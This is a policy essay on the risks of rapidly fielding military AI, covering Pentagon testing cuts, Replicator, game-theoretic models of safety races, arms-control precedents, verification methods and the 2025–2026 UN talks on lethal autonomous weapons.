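The memo's most concrete demand is that the newest commercial models reach troops within 30 days of their public release. At twenty trials a day, testers who began on the first day could complete 600 trials. If no trial failed, they could rule out error rates above about 0.5 percent, but they would have to start again with the next model. That much testing may be enough for a model that summarises maintenance reports, but one of the memo's seven leading projects covers AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

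Officials must also remove "blockers" in several listed areas, including testing and certification. This could mean removing obstacles to testing or removing tests that slow fielding. The instruction ends by referring to policies that inhibit rapid fielding, which favours the second reading. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. On its face, this includes many of the Pentagon's own rules on testing AI.

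The memo calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators "within days not years", and these could expose faults that a laboratory would miss. But the metrics it orders cover speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission, not how often a system attacks or recommends the wrong target.

The memo also ties doctrine to AI early, because each service must develop its ways of fighting together with the technology. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a funding review, so commanders will have fewer chances to learn how their units perform without AI. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, later called for standard test methods but also for faster deployment.

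### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 after a series of weapon failures, including M16 rifles that jammed in Vietnam. The office oversees realistic trials and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. On 27 May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered immediate cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the cuts to "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save $300 million a year.

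Sources give different starting figures. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut from 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Military Times (2025) counted 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, and reported a plan for 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader. The counts probably differ in their treatment of vacancies and support staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency under its present name, the Government Accountability Office, breaks down the authorised civilian posts by area:

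| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. On these figures, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly six. In January 2026 it was still about four, if the list had stayed the same length. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the Army's new rifle was among those removed.

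The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. One gap in expertise was electronic warfare, which includes jamming, and an assessor would need that knowledge to judge the example munition's radio link. Stopping work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding get even less attention. A letter from members of the two armed services committees (Senator Warren's office, 2026) cites the auditors' finding that the test office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. Test officials feared that the services could use this track to avoid operational tests. According to the letter, all the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Researchers had relied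 on them to learn about faults in weapons that the Pentagon rarely discusses.

These effects on staffing, oversight and access to data are well documented. Harm in the field is so far only plausible. Military Times (2026) notes that the auditors identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because new weapons take years to reach troops and the office has fewer people to find their faults.

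### Replicator's missed target

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The programme was meant to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, aerial drones and uncrewed boats among the systems chosen. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes in 2023, obtained $200 million for 2024 and requested another $500 million for 2025.

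Replicator had fielded hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline. Officials quoted by MeriTalk still called this major progress, since thousands more were on contract. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* (September 2025) cites a claim by the unit running the programme that it was on track, but doubts whether others could repeat its methods. When DefenseScoop (2025) asked about the programme's status and cost, officials gave little beyond a general statement.

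DroneXL (2025), citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that several of the chosen drones repeatedly failed in testing. Responsible Statecraft, citing the same investigation, reports glitches and difficulties integrating the systems. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon has since moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

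Replicator missed its numerical target, but the public evidence does not establish why. Choosing immature drones to meet a deadline is one plausible cause. Another is slow procurement. A witness told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon could meet such timelines only in very limited circumstances and outside its normal budgeting rules. The reported failures occurred in testing, which is the right place to find them. A programme judged only by deliveries might have sent the same drones to troops and counted them as a success.

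### The effect of race rhetoric on safety standards

These decisions rest on a belief that the United States is in an AI race. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of such a race weakens risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry.

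Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the study of risk in nuclear power. Starr held that engineers should estimate a risk and that society should decide, through its political institutions, how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of everyday risks people already accept. He proposed this limit during a nuclear arms race, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why rivalry with China should excuse AI from similar limits.

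No comparable public process has set thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead, justifying them by the supposed race and by speculative dangers to humanity. Familiar terms have changed meaning as a result. A safety case used to be a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system was acceptably safe for a particular use, but in some companies' frameworks it has become a way of setting targets for a general model. "Red-teaming" now often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful, without defining the setting in which the harm would occur.

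An official may then see the words "safety case" and assume that the model has met an engineering standard. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. A high score on general puzzles would not show that the example munition can tell a lorry from a tank at dusk. They also include a table of safety integrity levels, an industrial engineering scale with specific thresholds. The timer that disarms the munition's warhead would reach only the lowest of the four levels if it failed once in every 50 uses.

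They conclude that the race argument is self-defeating, because the United States may give its rivals an advantage if it accepts unreliable and easily attacked models to stay ahead.

The point about general tests is sound. The January 2026 memo, published nine months later, is also strong evidence for part of the argument, because it uses the idea of a race to justify accepting more risk. But it does not show that race rhetoric caused any particular weapon to miss a threshold. The Pentagon's main safety standard stayed in force, and it never set a fixed limit on acceptable risk that the rhetoric could have weakened. Officials might have cut tests anyway to save money, and in formal models of racing, fear of falling behind can reduce safety effort whatever leaders say.

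The Cold War precedent is also less reassuring than Khlaaf and Myers West imply. Public limits for power stations did not stop the White House from deploying MIRVs against its own arms control agency's advice. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a benchmark, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to test for unfamiliar failures, but assessors should still consider how many lorries human gunners would hit.

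### What delay costs

Delaying a weapon for more testing can also lead to deaths. If a new drone would save twenty soldiers' lives a month, a hundred more soldiers could die during five months of extra tests. The United States lost dozens of MQ-9 Reaper drones in the war against Iran, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the Air Force now wants a cheaper successor much sooner. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) also treats the Navy's need for such systems as urgent, and says that leadership and organisation are holding the Navy back.

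Ukraine offers the best evidence for learning about weapons by fielding them. Observers estimate that it has used as many as 10,000 cheap uncrewed systems a month. At that rate, engineers can hear about a fault within days, change the design and see whether the next batch does better. If an enemy changes jamming frequencies every few weeks, a five-month trial would be partly obsolete before it ended. Fast iteration can also find faults that a slower programme would miss, because real opponents try things that testers do not think of.

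A simple calculation shows when extra testing is worth the wait. Let *s* be the lives the weapon would save each month, *t* the months of testing, *q* the probability of a serious fault, *c* the chance that the tests would catch it, and *L* the lives it would otherwise cost. Counting only lives, the tests are worth the delay if:

*q* × *c* × *L* > *s* × *t*

Suppose *s* is 20, *t* is 5, *q* is 10 percent and *c* is 80 percent. The tests are worth it only if the fault would cause more than 1,250 deaths. If crews would notice a fault in a small drone after a few bad strikes, it would cause far fewer, so the army should field the drone and keep watching it. In peacetime, if there is a 2 percent chance that war will break out during the five months, the expected loss from waiting is at most two lives, and the tests are worth it if the fault would cause more than 25 deaths.

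The result depends on whose lives the army counts. A state will set *L* too low if it leaves out foreign lorry drivers or the people who might die when a mistaken strike starts a wider war.

The case for fielding early is strongest when each weapon is cheap, the army can withdraw it quickly, and somebody reliably sees what it hits. An army could give the first few hundred munitions to selected crews, with a second drone filming every strike, before it buys thousands. Some American programmes have moved in this direction. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports an effort to give commercial firms realistic test sites, which most of them cannot otherwise use. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) describes a competition that precedes a planned purchase of about 60,000 drones.

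Testing need not slow a programme down, either. A December 2025 GAO report recommends involving testers early, repeating tests as the design changes and collecting users' views throughout. GAO found these practices largely missing from the rules for major weapons programmes. Rejecting the daylight camera after an early test could save the army the $40 million repair and the months needed to carry it out.

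Learning by fielding a system fails when use doesn't reveal its faults, or when the first fault to appear causes a disaster. Missile defence interceptors sat in their silos for years without facing an attack, so only tests could reveal their faults. Nuclear warning systems can't rely on real attacks to reveal their faults either, and a single mistake could be irreversible. Militaries may use decision-support software every day and still misjudge how well it works if they record burnt lorries as destroyed tanks. With MIRVs, the problem was reversing the decision to field them, which the United States could no longer do alone once the Soviet Union had its own.

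The January 2026 memo doesn't sort systems this way. Its 30-day target applies both to a model that drafts emails and to one that helps choose what to attack.

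## How rivalry lowers safety effort and how agreements can raise it

In his memo, Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfect systems. Two rivals can each reach that conclusion for sensible reasons and both end up worse off. Game theorists have built simple models of how this happens.

### A race in which each side chooses its own safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The same model can describe states racing to field a weapon. Each state has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The state with the highest score wins and uses its technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

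A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its technology works, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the state doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The model looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no state could do better by changing only its own. Suppose that none of the *n* states knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But whenever the state wins, the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

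*s* = μ / (*en*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so states choose full safety whenever the formula gives 1 or more. With two states, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of such races end in disaster. With a μ of 2, capability matters more and a state gains less by skipping precautions, so both choose full safety.

The paper has similar formulas for states that know only their own capability and for states that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

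| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two states, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five states, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two states, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

### Why knowing more about a rival can increase the danger

In the first row, the danger grows as the states learn more. When each state knows only its own capability, weak states cut the most corners on safety, but the more capable state still wins, so the risk of disaster is serious only if both are weak. When they know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong.

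Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake by dropping its own safety level to just under 0.3. The rival would then expect a payoff of nearly 0.3, compared with 0.25 from losing. To remove that incentive, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4. The rival could then expect at most 0.2 from overtaking, the same as from losing.

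The last row shows the opposite result. When enmity is moderate and capability matters less, shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

Luck also changes the result. In the original model the highest score always wins, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the weaker state a chance. Its "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins 99 percent of the time when *m* is 50, 65 percent when it is 6 and 52 percent when it is 1. In one worked case, shared knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. In less decisive races, cutting corners does little to help even a close rival, and a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to try.

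Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik spurred the United States to speed up. These cases illustrate the paper's model and are not independent tests of it.

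Most military AI is probably not very decisive, because a slightly better classifier rarely wins a war. Low decisiveness favours openness, but states act on their leaders' beliefs, and a defence secretary who writes that "speed wins" is describing a decisive race.

### When making a technology safer backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, field a cautious version that it understands well, or field the most capable version it can build. The most capable version gives that state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

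In one low-enmity example, the cautious version of a technology has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the most capable version's risk is above about 20 percent, the states can settle on using only the cautious version, if any, until someone has fully mastered the technology. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both use the most capable version at every stage. Cutting that version's risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore lead the states to switch to it, which would raise the risk of a typical attempt from 5 to 16 percent. Further improvements would lower the risk again.

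Economists call this risk compensation. Commanders might refuse to use the example munition near towns because it mistakes one lorry in ten for a tank at dusk. If a new classifier halves that rate, they may start using it there and hit more lorries than before. An assessor should therefore ask how a fix will change both the weapon's error rate and its use. This is not a reason to withhold a fix from munitions that crews already launch near towns.

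At high enmity, states may already be using their riskiest versions, so safety improvements are more likely to help. A capable state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, because it has a good chance of winning only if it gambles. In this model, lowering enmity never increases the danger.

### How well the models fit military AI

Safety and speed do conflict when an army has 30 days to field a new model. It is also realistic to assume secrecy. A false alarm in a nuclear warning centre can reasonably be described as a disaster that harms both rivals.

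Other assumptions fit military AI badly. It has no finish line, and both sides field their weapons, so the state that is behind can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that safety falls further in this case, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other. If both states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its own capability or the other's, the safety level they choose can fall by half.

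Precautions don't always delay a weapon, and rivalry gives a state reasons to take those that save money or improve performance. For example, early trials can prevent expensive refits, and a classifier that mistakes fewer lorries for military targets wastes fewer warheads.

A strike on a lorry harms someone who isn't a player in the model. Stafford and colleagues report similar results when a disaster mainly hurts the state that caused it, but a state has even less reason for caution when the victims are foreigners. The models also assume that a state knows how safe its technology is, but an army that has skipped its trials doesn't know how much safety it has given up.

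### What negotiation changes inside a programme

In the first row of the table, each state knows only its own capability. If both agreed to full safety, the more capable one would still win, the risk of disaster would fall from 33 percent to zero, and each state's expected payoff would rise from one-third to one-half. The agreement would be hard to keep if the states knew each other's capabilities and were closely matched, because a state 0.1 behind could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.9 and raise its payoff from zero to nearly 0.9.

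No treaty could make military AI fully safe, but negotiators can change parts of a risk assessment, and they might start with definitions. In *AI and International Security*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas argues that managing these risks first requires a shared vocabulary. The standards it cites differ even on the definition of risk. One defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and another as a combination of probability and severity. Suppose two states agreed to count any unplanned border crossing by an armed drone as an incident. The drone's engineers would then have to record stray flights that hit nothing, and the programme would have a reason to pay for software that turns the drone back at the border.

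States could also exchange test methods and incident reports. If one army reported that a certain type of classifier fails in low sun, another army's testers would add trials at dusk, and 29 trials might be enough to find the fault. If five armies used similar munitions and pooled their reports, they would expect about three mistaken strikes in total, instead of about three each, before they had a good chance of noticing a fault. But an enemy that learned of an unfixed weakness would know when to move its tanks, so armies would probably share only faults they had corrected.

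An agreed limit becomes a design requirement that a programme manager can't trade away to meet a deadline. Suppose the two states with automated border patrols agreed that neither would send more than 0.8 drones for every one it detected. An incident that began with ten drones would then shrink to fewer than one after six exchanges, instead of growing. Because both states would accept the same limit, neither would be at a disadvantage to the other.

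States can also accept limits as part of a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if both states gain more by keeping it than by breaking it, which depends on the size of the gap between them.

Verification adds work because engineers must build the weapon so that outsiders can check it. A duty to consider an opponent's response adds a question that safety engineers and lawyers don't have to ask. For the 5,000 radar-hunting munitions, someone would have to write down how the neighbouring state might respond, and whether a smaller order or a shorter range would still meet the army's needs. The United States has tried to impose such a duty.

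### The arms control impact statements

In November 1975, less than a year after Kissinger's remark about MIRVs, Congress required certain budget requests to include a "complete statement" of a programme's effect on arms control policy and negotiations. The rule covered all nuclear weapons programmes, as well as other weapons programmes costing more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year. It also covered any other programme that the National Security Council, on the advice of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought might have a significant effect.

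The results were poor. *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement* (Staats, 1977), an evaluation by the head of Congress's audit agency, found that the executive branch had sent 16 statements in the first year, when about 70 programmes might have needed one. Most were no longer than a paragraph and dwelt on the programme's advantages. They arrived in August 1976, after Congress had authorised the defence budget. The next year, the executive branch sent 26 statements and a list of 76 programmes that it said had no effect on arms control. Congress's research service thought about half of those 76 needed statements too.

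The Pentagon and the energy research agency drafted the first set, which covered their own programmes. Defence officials feared giving critics arguments to use, and one complained that Congress had "asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot". National Security Council staff based the second set on the arms control agency's analyses, but it was little better. Staats compared ten of those analyses with the published versions and found that the analyses were longer but only occasionally more critical.

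The arms control agency was reluctant to press harder because it relied on the Pentagon for information it needed in real negotiations. Defence officials who had once answered its questions by telephone began to insist on meetings, and sometimes wouldn't let its analysts take notes. The agency spent 6,400 staff-hours on the second set, much of that time arguing about what the law required.

The cost thresholds covered routine purchases of ammunition but could exclude a cheap biological weapon. They would work even less well for software, because retraining the example munition to hunt radars might cost a few million dollars and alarm a neighbour more than a billion-dollar order for transport aircraft. The Pentagon also interpreted "negotiations" as talks already under way, so a statement could leave out a weapon's effect on any future agreement.

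In 1978, Congress amended the rule to cover "technology with potential military application". That year, GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* found that the latest statements covered only about half of the 300 budget items that met the criteria. Congress abolished the requirement in 1994. The same thresholds, never adjusted for inflation, remain in a section of the U.S. Code intended to help the secretary of state with arms control.

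In *Un-Repeal*, Koplow calls the statements a "conspicuous failure" that hardly ever changed a decision, but proposes reviving them in a modified form. He compares them with environmental impact statements, which began only a few years earlier and spread around the world. Staats also thought the idea had merit, and suggested looking at early research, when a design is easier to change.

A risk assessment requirement for military AI could cover any system able to find or attack another state's nuclear forces or warning sensors, whatever it costs. The assessors would need their own legal right to information and a deadline before Congress votes. They should also assess related programmes together, as some of the critics Staats cites preferred, because a neighbour may fear a combination of weapons more than any one of them.

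### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other during the Cold War, and either navy could have mistaken a dangerous manoeuvre for an attack. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes the speed of the talks that followed to their practical nature. Naval staffs conducted them in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention.

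According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement of May 1972 requires notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchange information about incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review the agreement. In 1973 they also promised not to make simulated attacks on each other's non-military ships. The 1972 agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

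The agreement did not end dangerous behaviour. The Naval Historical Foundation (2022) reports that the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating it six times in eight days in April 1980, during exercises in the Barents Sea, and reported two more incidents that month. US Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington, and the head of the Navy considered postponing the annual review. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in 2016.

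The 1980 protests show that the complaints channel worked during a bad period in relations, but working out how many collisions the agreement prevented would require knowing how the two navies would have behaved without it. Other governments evidently found such agreements useful, since the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed them.

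This is a good model for some military AI because each side can see a violation for itself. A captain knows when an aircraft has flown too close, whatever software was flying it. A similar agreement on uncrewed ships and patrol drones could require notice of trials near another state's forces, and a signal showing that a vessel has no crew. Engineers would have to build the signal and test how the navigation software behaves when a foreign warship crosses the vessel's path.

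### The ban on blinding lasers

States can also ban a weapon before armies depend on it. On 13 October 1995, a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol on blinding lasers under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) describes this as the first time in more than a century that states had banned the use of a specific weapon before it was widely deployed. The main talks on autonomous weapons are held under the same convention.

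Agreement had seemed unlikely. A Swedish proposal to ban anti-personnel lasers failed in 1988, according to a legal memorandum in a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). By 1995 the United States had ten tactical laser programmes and opposed the protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (1995). A Chinese company had used an arms fair in the Philippines to advertise a laser for injuring people's eyesight.

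American policy changed before the vote in Vienna. After three experimental lasers went to Somalia in January 1995, the commander there, Anthony Zinni, prohibited using them to dazzle people. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that 51 members of Congress then urged the defence secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a contract for 50 prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. The next day, as Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* recounts, Perry reversed the policy on blinding. The approaching conference probably helped force the decision, as did pressure from Congress and officers.

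The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It allows other military lasers, such as rangefinders, but requires precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people. A programme manager therefore has to change a laser's purpose or power at the design stage, and the army has to change how it trains crews.

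The protocol's four short articles do not provide for inspections. States accepted this partly because they gave up little, since blinding lasers had no established place in their war plans and the useful lasers remained legal. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, already have military uses that states value highly. A test based on what a weapon is "specifically designed" to do would also miss the example munition, which was designed to hit tanks, not lorries. The protocol is a better precedent for a narrow ban, such as one on software that can order a nuclear launch without human approval.

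### What inspectors could check

Nuclear treaties rely on things that inspectors can count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by a treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement shows whether a neural network will behave dangerously, and the paper describes research into networks' inner workings as too immature to fill the gap. It therefore calls for AI researchers and arms control specialists to develop new methods together. It also discusses confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

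Hardware is the easiest part of a weapon to check. Inspectors could count the munitions stored near a border or confirm that none carries a sensor for homing in on radars. But the example munition needs the same camera and processor whether an operator or the classifier chooses the target, so inspectors can't tell which one chooses by counting munitions. Monitoring large data centres wouldn't help much either, because engineers can train a vehicle classifier on modest equipment. It would be more useful for checking limits on the largest language models.

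A more informative design would arm the warhead only when a radio signal reached a circuit separate from the main computer. Inspectors could examine that circuit. However, an army that expects heavy jamming would probably reject this design.

Inspectors could check software without reading it by using a digital fingerprint, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. If 50 of 5,000 munitions carried unapproved software, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But crews could load a different version the next day, and a munition could be rigged to report the approved fingerprint while running other software.

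Conduct is harder to fake because other states can watch it. Radars and satellites can show whether patrol drones keep their distance or stop after a set number of exchanges, but not whether an officer reviewed each launch before approving it or approved them all without looking. A reply within a tenth of a second would suggest that no person was involved, but engineers could add a delay. Good conduct in peacetime is also weak evidence of what the software will do in a war.

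Logs could help investigators after an incident. If every entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, nobody can rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain. An army could give the latest fingerprint to a rival each day without revealing the log's contents. After a strike on a lorry across the border, the army could disclose the relevant entries to show which classifier was in use and who had approved the launch. The chain would prove that nobody had altered the log later, but not that the entries were true or complete.

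States might also let each other observe tests. Observers could choose the lighting and the vehicles at random, watch the trials and learn only whether the classifier passed. Inspectors could then use the classifier's fingerprint to look for the same version on fielded munitions. Reporting only a pass or a fail would protect military secrets and limit how much each side learned about its rival's capability. In a decisive race, that knowledge could tempt both sides to put less effort into safety.

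Sceptics of such agreements argue first that software is easy to change. A munition that requires an operator's permission to attack may need only one altered setting to attack without it, and no peacetime inspection can show which setting a state will choose in a war. A more thorough inspection might reveal weaknesses in the munition's target classifier and help the other side build better decoys. Much of the technology also comes from private companies, which can replace a model several times while diplomats negotiate about it.

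These are good reasons to doubt a general treaty on military AI, but inspectors only need to detect cheating that is large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. If only five of the 5,000 munitions carried unapproved software, a check of 300 would have about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one, but so few munitions would hardly decide a war. Nuclear command is different, because a single hidden connection between a warning system and a launch system could be catastrophic, and random checks would probably miss it.

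Some precautions are worth taking even if nobody can verify them. A state that keeps its radar and satellite warnings on separate displays is less likely to launch missiles by mistake, whatever its rival does. The rival benefits too, and could separate its own warnings in return without either side inspecting the other's command centre.

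## The talks on military AI and the disputes over them

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which produced the ban on blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal meetings for three years before setting up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. The talks have produced principles, drafts and some shared vocabulary, but no binding rule on how to assess a weapon.

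### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. One makes risk assessment and mitigation part of designing, developing, testing and deploying new technology in any weapon. Under others, humanitarian law applies in full, people remain accountable because they can't transfer responsibility to a machine, and states should consider the danger of hacking or of terrorists acquiring a weapon.

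The principle on risk is broader than Article 36, which concerns only whether a weapon is lawful. But the principle doesn't define risk, and it leaves each state to decide who assesses it, how, and whose deaths count. An army that ran 3,000 trials of the example munition, many of them at dusk, would satisfy the principle, but an army whose engineers only discussed lorries for an afternoon arguably would too.

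The principles are voluntary, and no state has to report what it has done to apply them. In September 2026 India proposed that states use the experts' group to discuss how they apply the principles at home, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory talks, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

### What the experts drafted

From 2024 to 2026 the group had a mandate to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States could therefore work on the content without first settling whether it would become a treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows how far they had got by 18 December 2025. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

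The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on 4 September 2026 that the experts understood the final version of this definition to depend on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class, such as tanks, is covered. The example munition would therefore count, probably even in the mode in which an operator picks each vehicle. Software that only recommends targets to an officer would not count, because it does not engage them.

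Some of the December draft's rules repeat existing law, such as the ban on weapons that armies can't aim at military targets. Another would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. To keep such weapons under human judgement and control, states should:

- limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself
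- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning in the field
- make sure that it can be switched off in time, or that it destroys or disables itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The example munition already meets most of these conditions. The operator draws its search area, its timer disarms the warhead after forty minutes, and its classifier does not change in flight. Even if it met all the conditions, it could still hit lorries in low sun, because they limit the damage from faults but not the number of faults.

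Under the draft's provisions on testing and review, states should test a weapon, including in realistic simulations, until they understand its capabilities, its limits and its likely effects in different circumstances. They should carry out legal reviews and repeat them after any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets. They should also take measures against bias in data and against automation bias.

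The draft doesn't specify a number of trials, a confidence level or a maximum error rate, and doesn't require the testers to be independent of the developers. A programme with 300 error-free midday trials could reasonably claim to understand its munition. The rule on modifications is more useful because it would clearly cover retraining the classifier to attack pickup trucks. Engineers would still need tests to tell whether a smaller update had a significant impact.

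The draft also requires states to investigate possible violations of humanitarian law. This requirement might not cover a munition that strays over a border and hits an army truck, although such a strike could start a war.

### What the September 2026 report left out

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. It kept the two-part structure of prohibitions and regulations but cut a good deal of the text in the last days before adoption. The table compares the final report with the December draft.

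| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | Included | Included |
| Review of modified weapons | Included if the change is significant | Left for later talks |
| Testing | Trials and realistic simulations | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and effects; details of testing left for later |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
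| Making, buying or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States to refrain, with narrow exceptions | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them | Removed |

The chair himself removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties states already had (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Switzerland called the remaining text "a minimum substantive basis" and warned against further cuts.

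Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the further cuts that followed, and attributes the cuts to states including Russia and the United States. Two diplomatic sources told the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that both countries had proposed late changes and deletions. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

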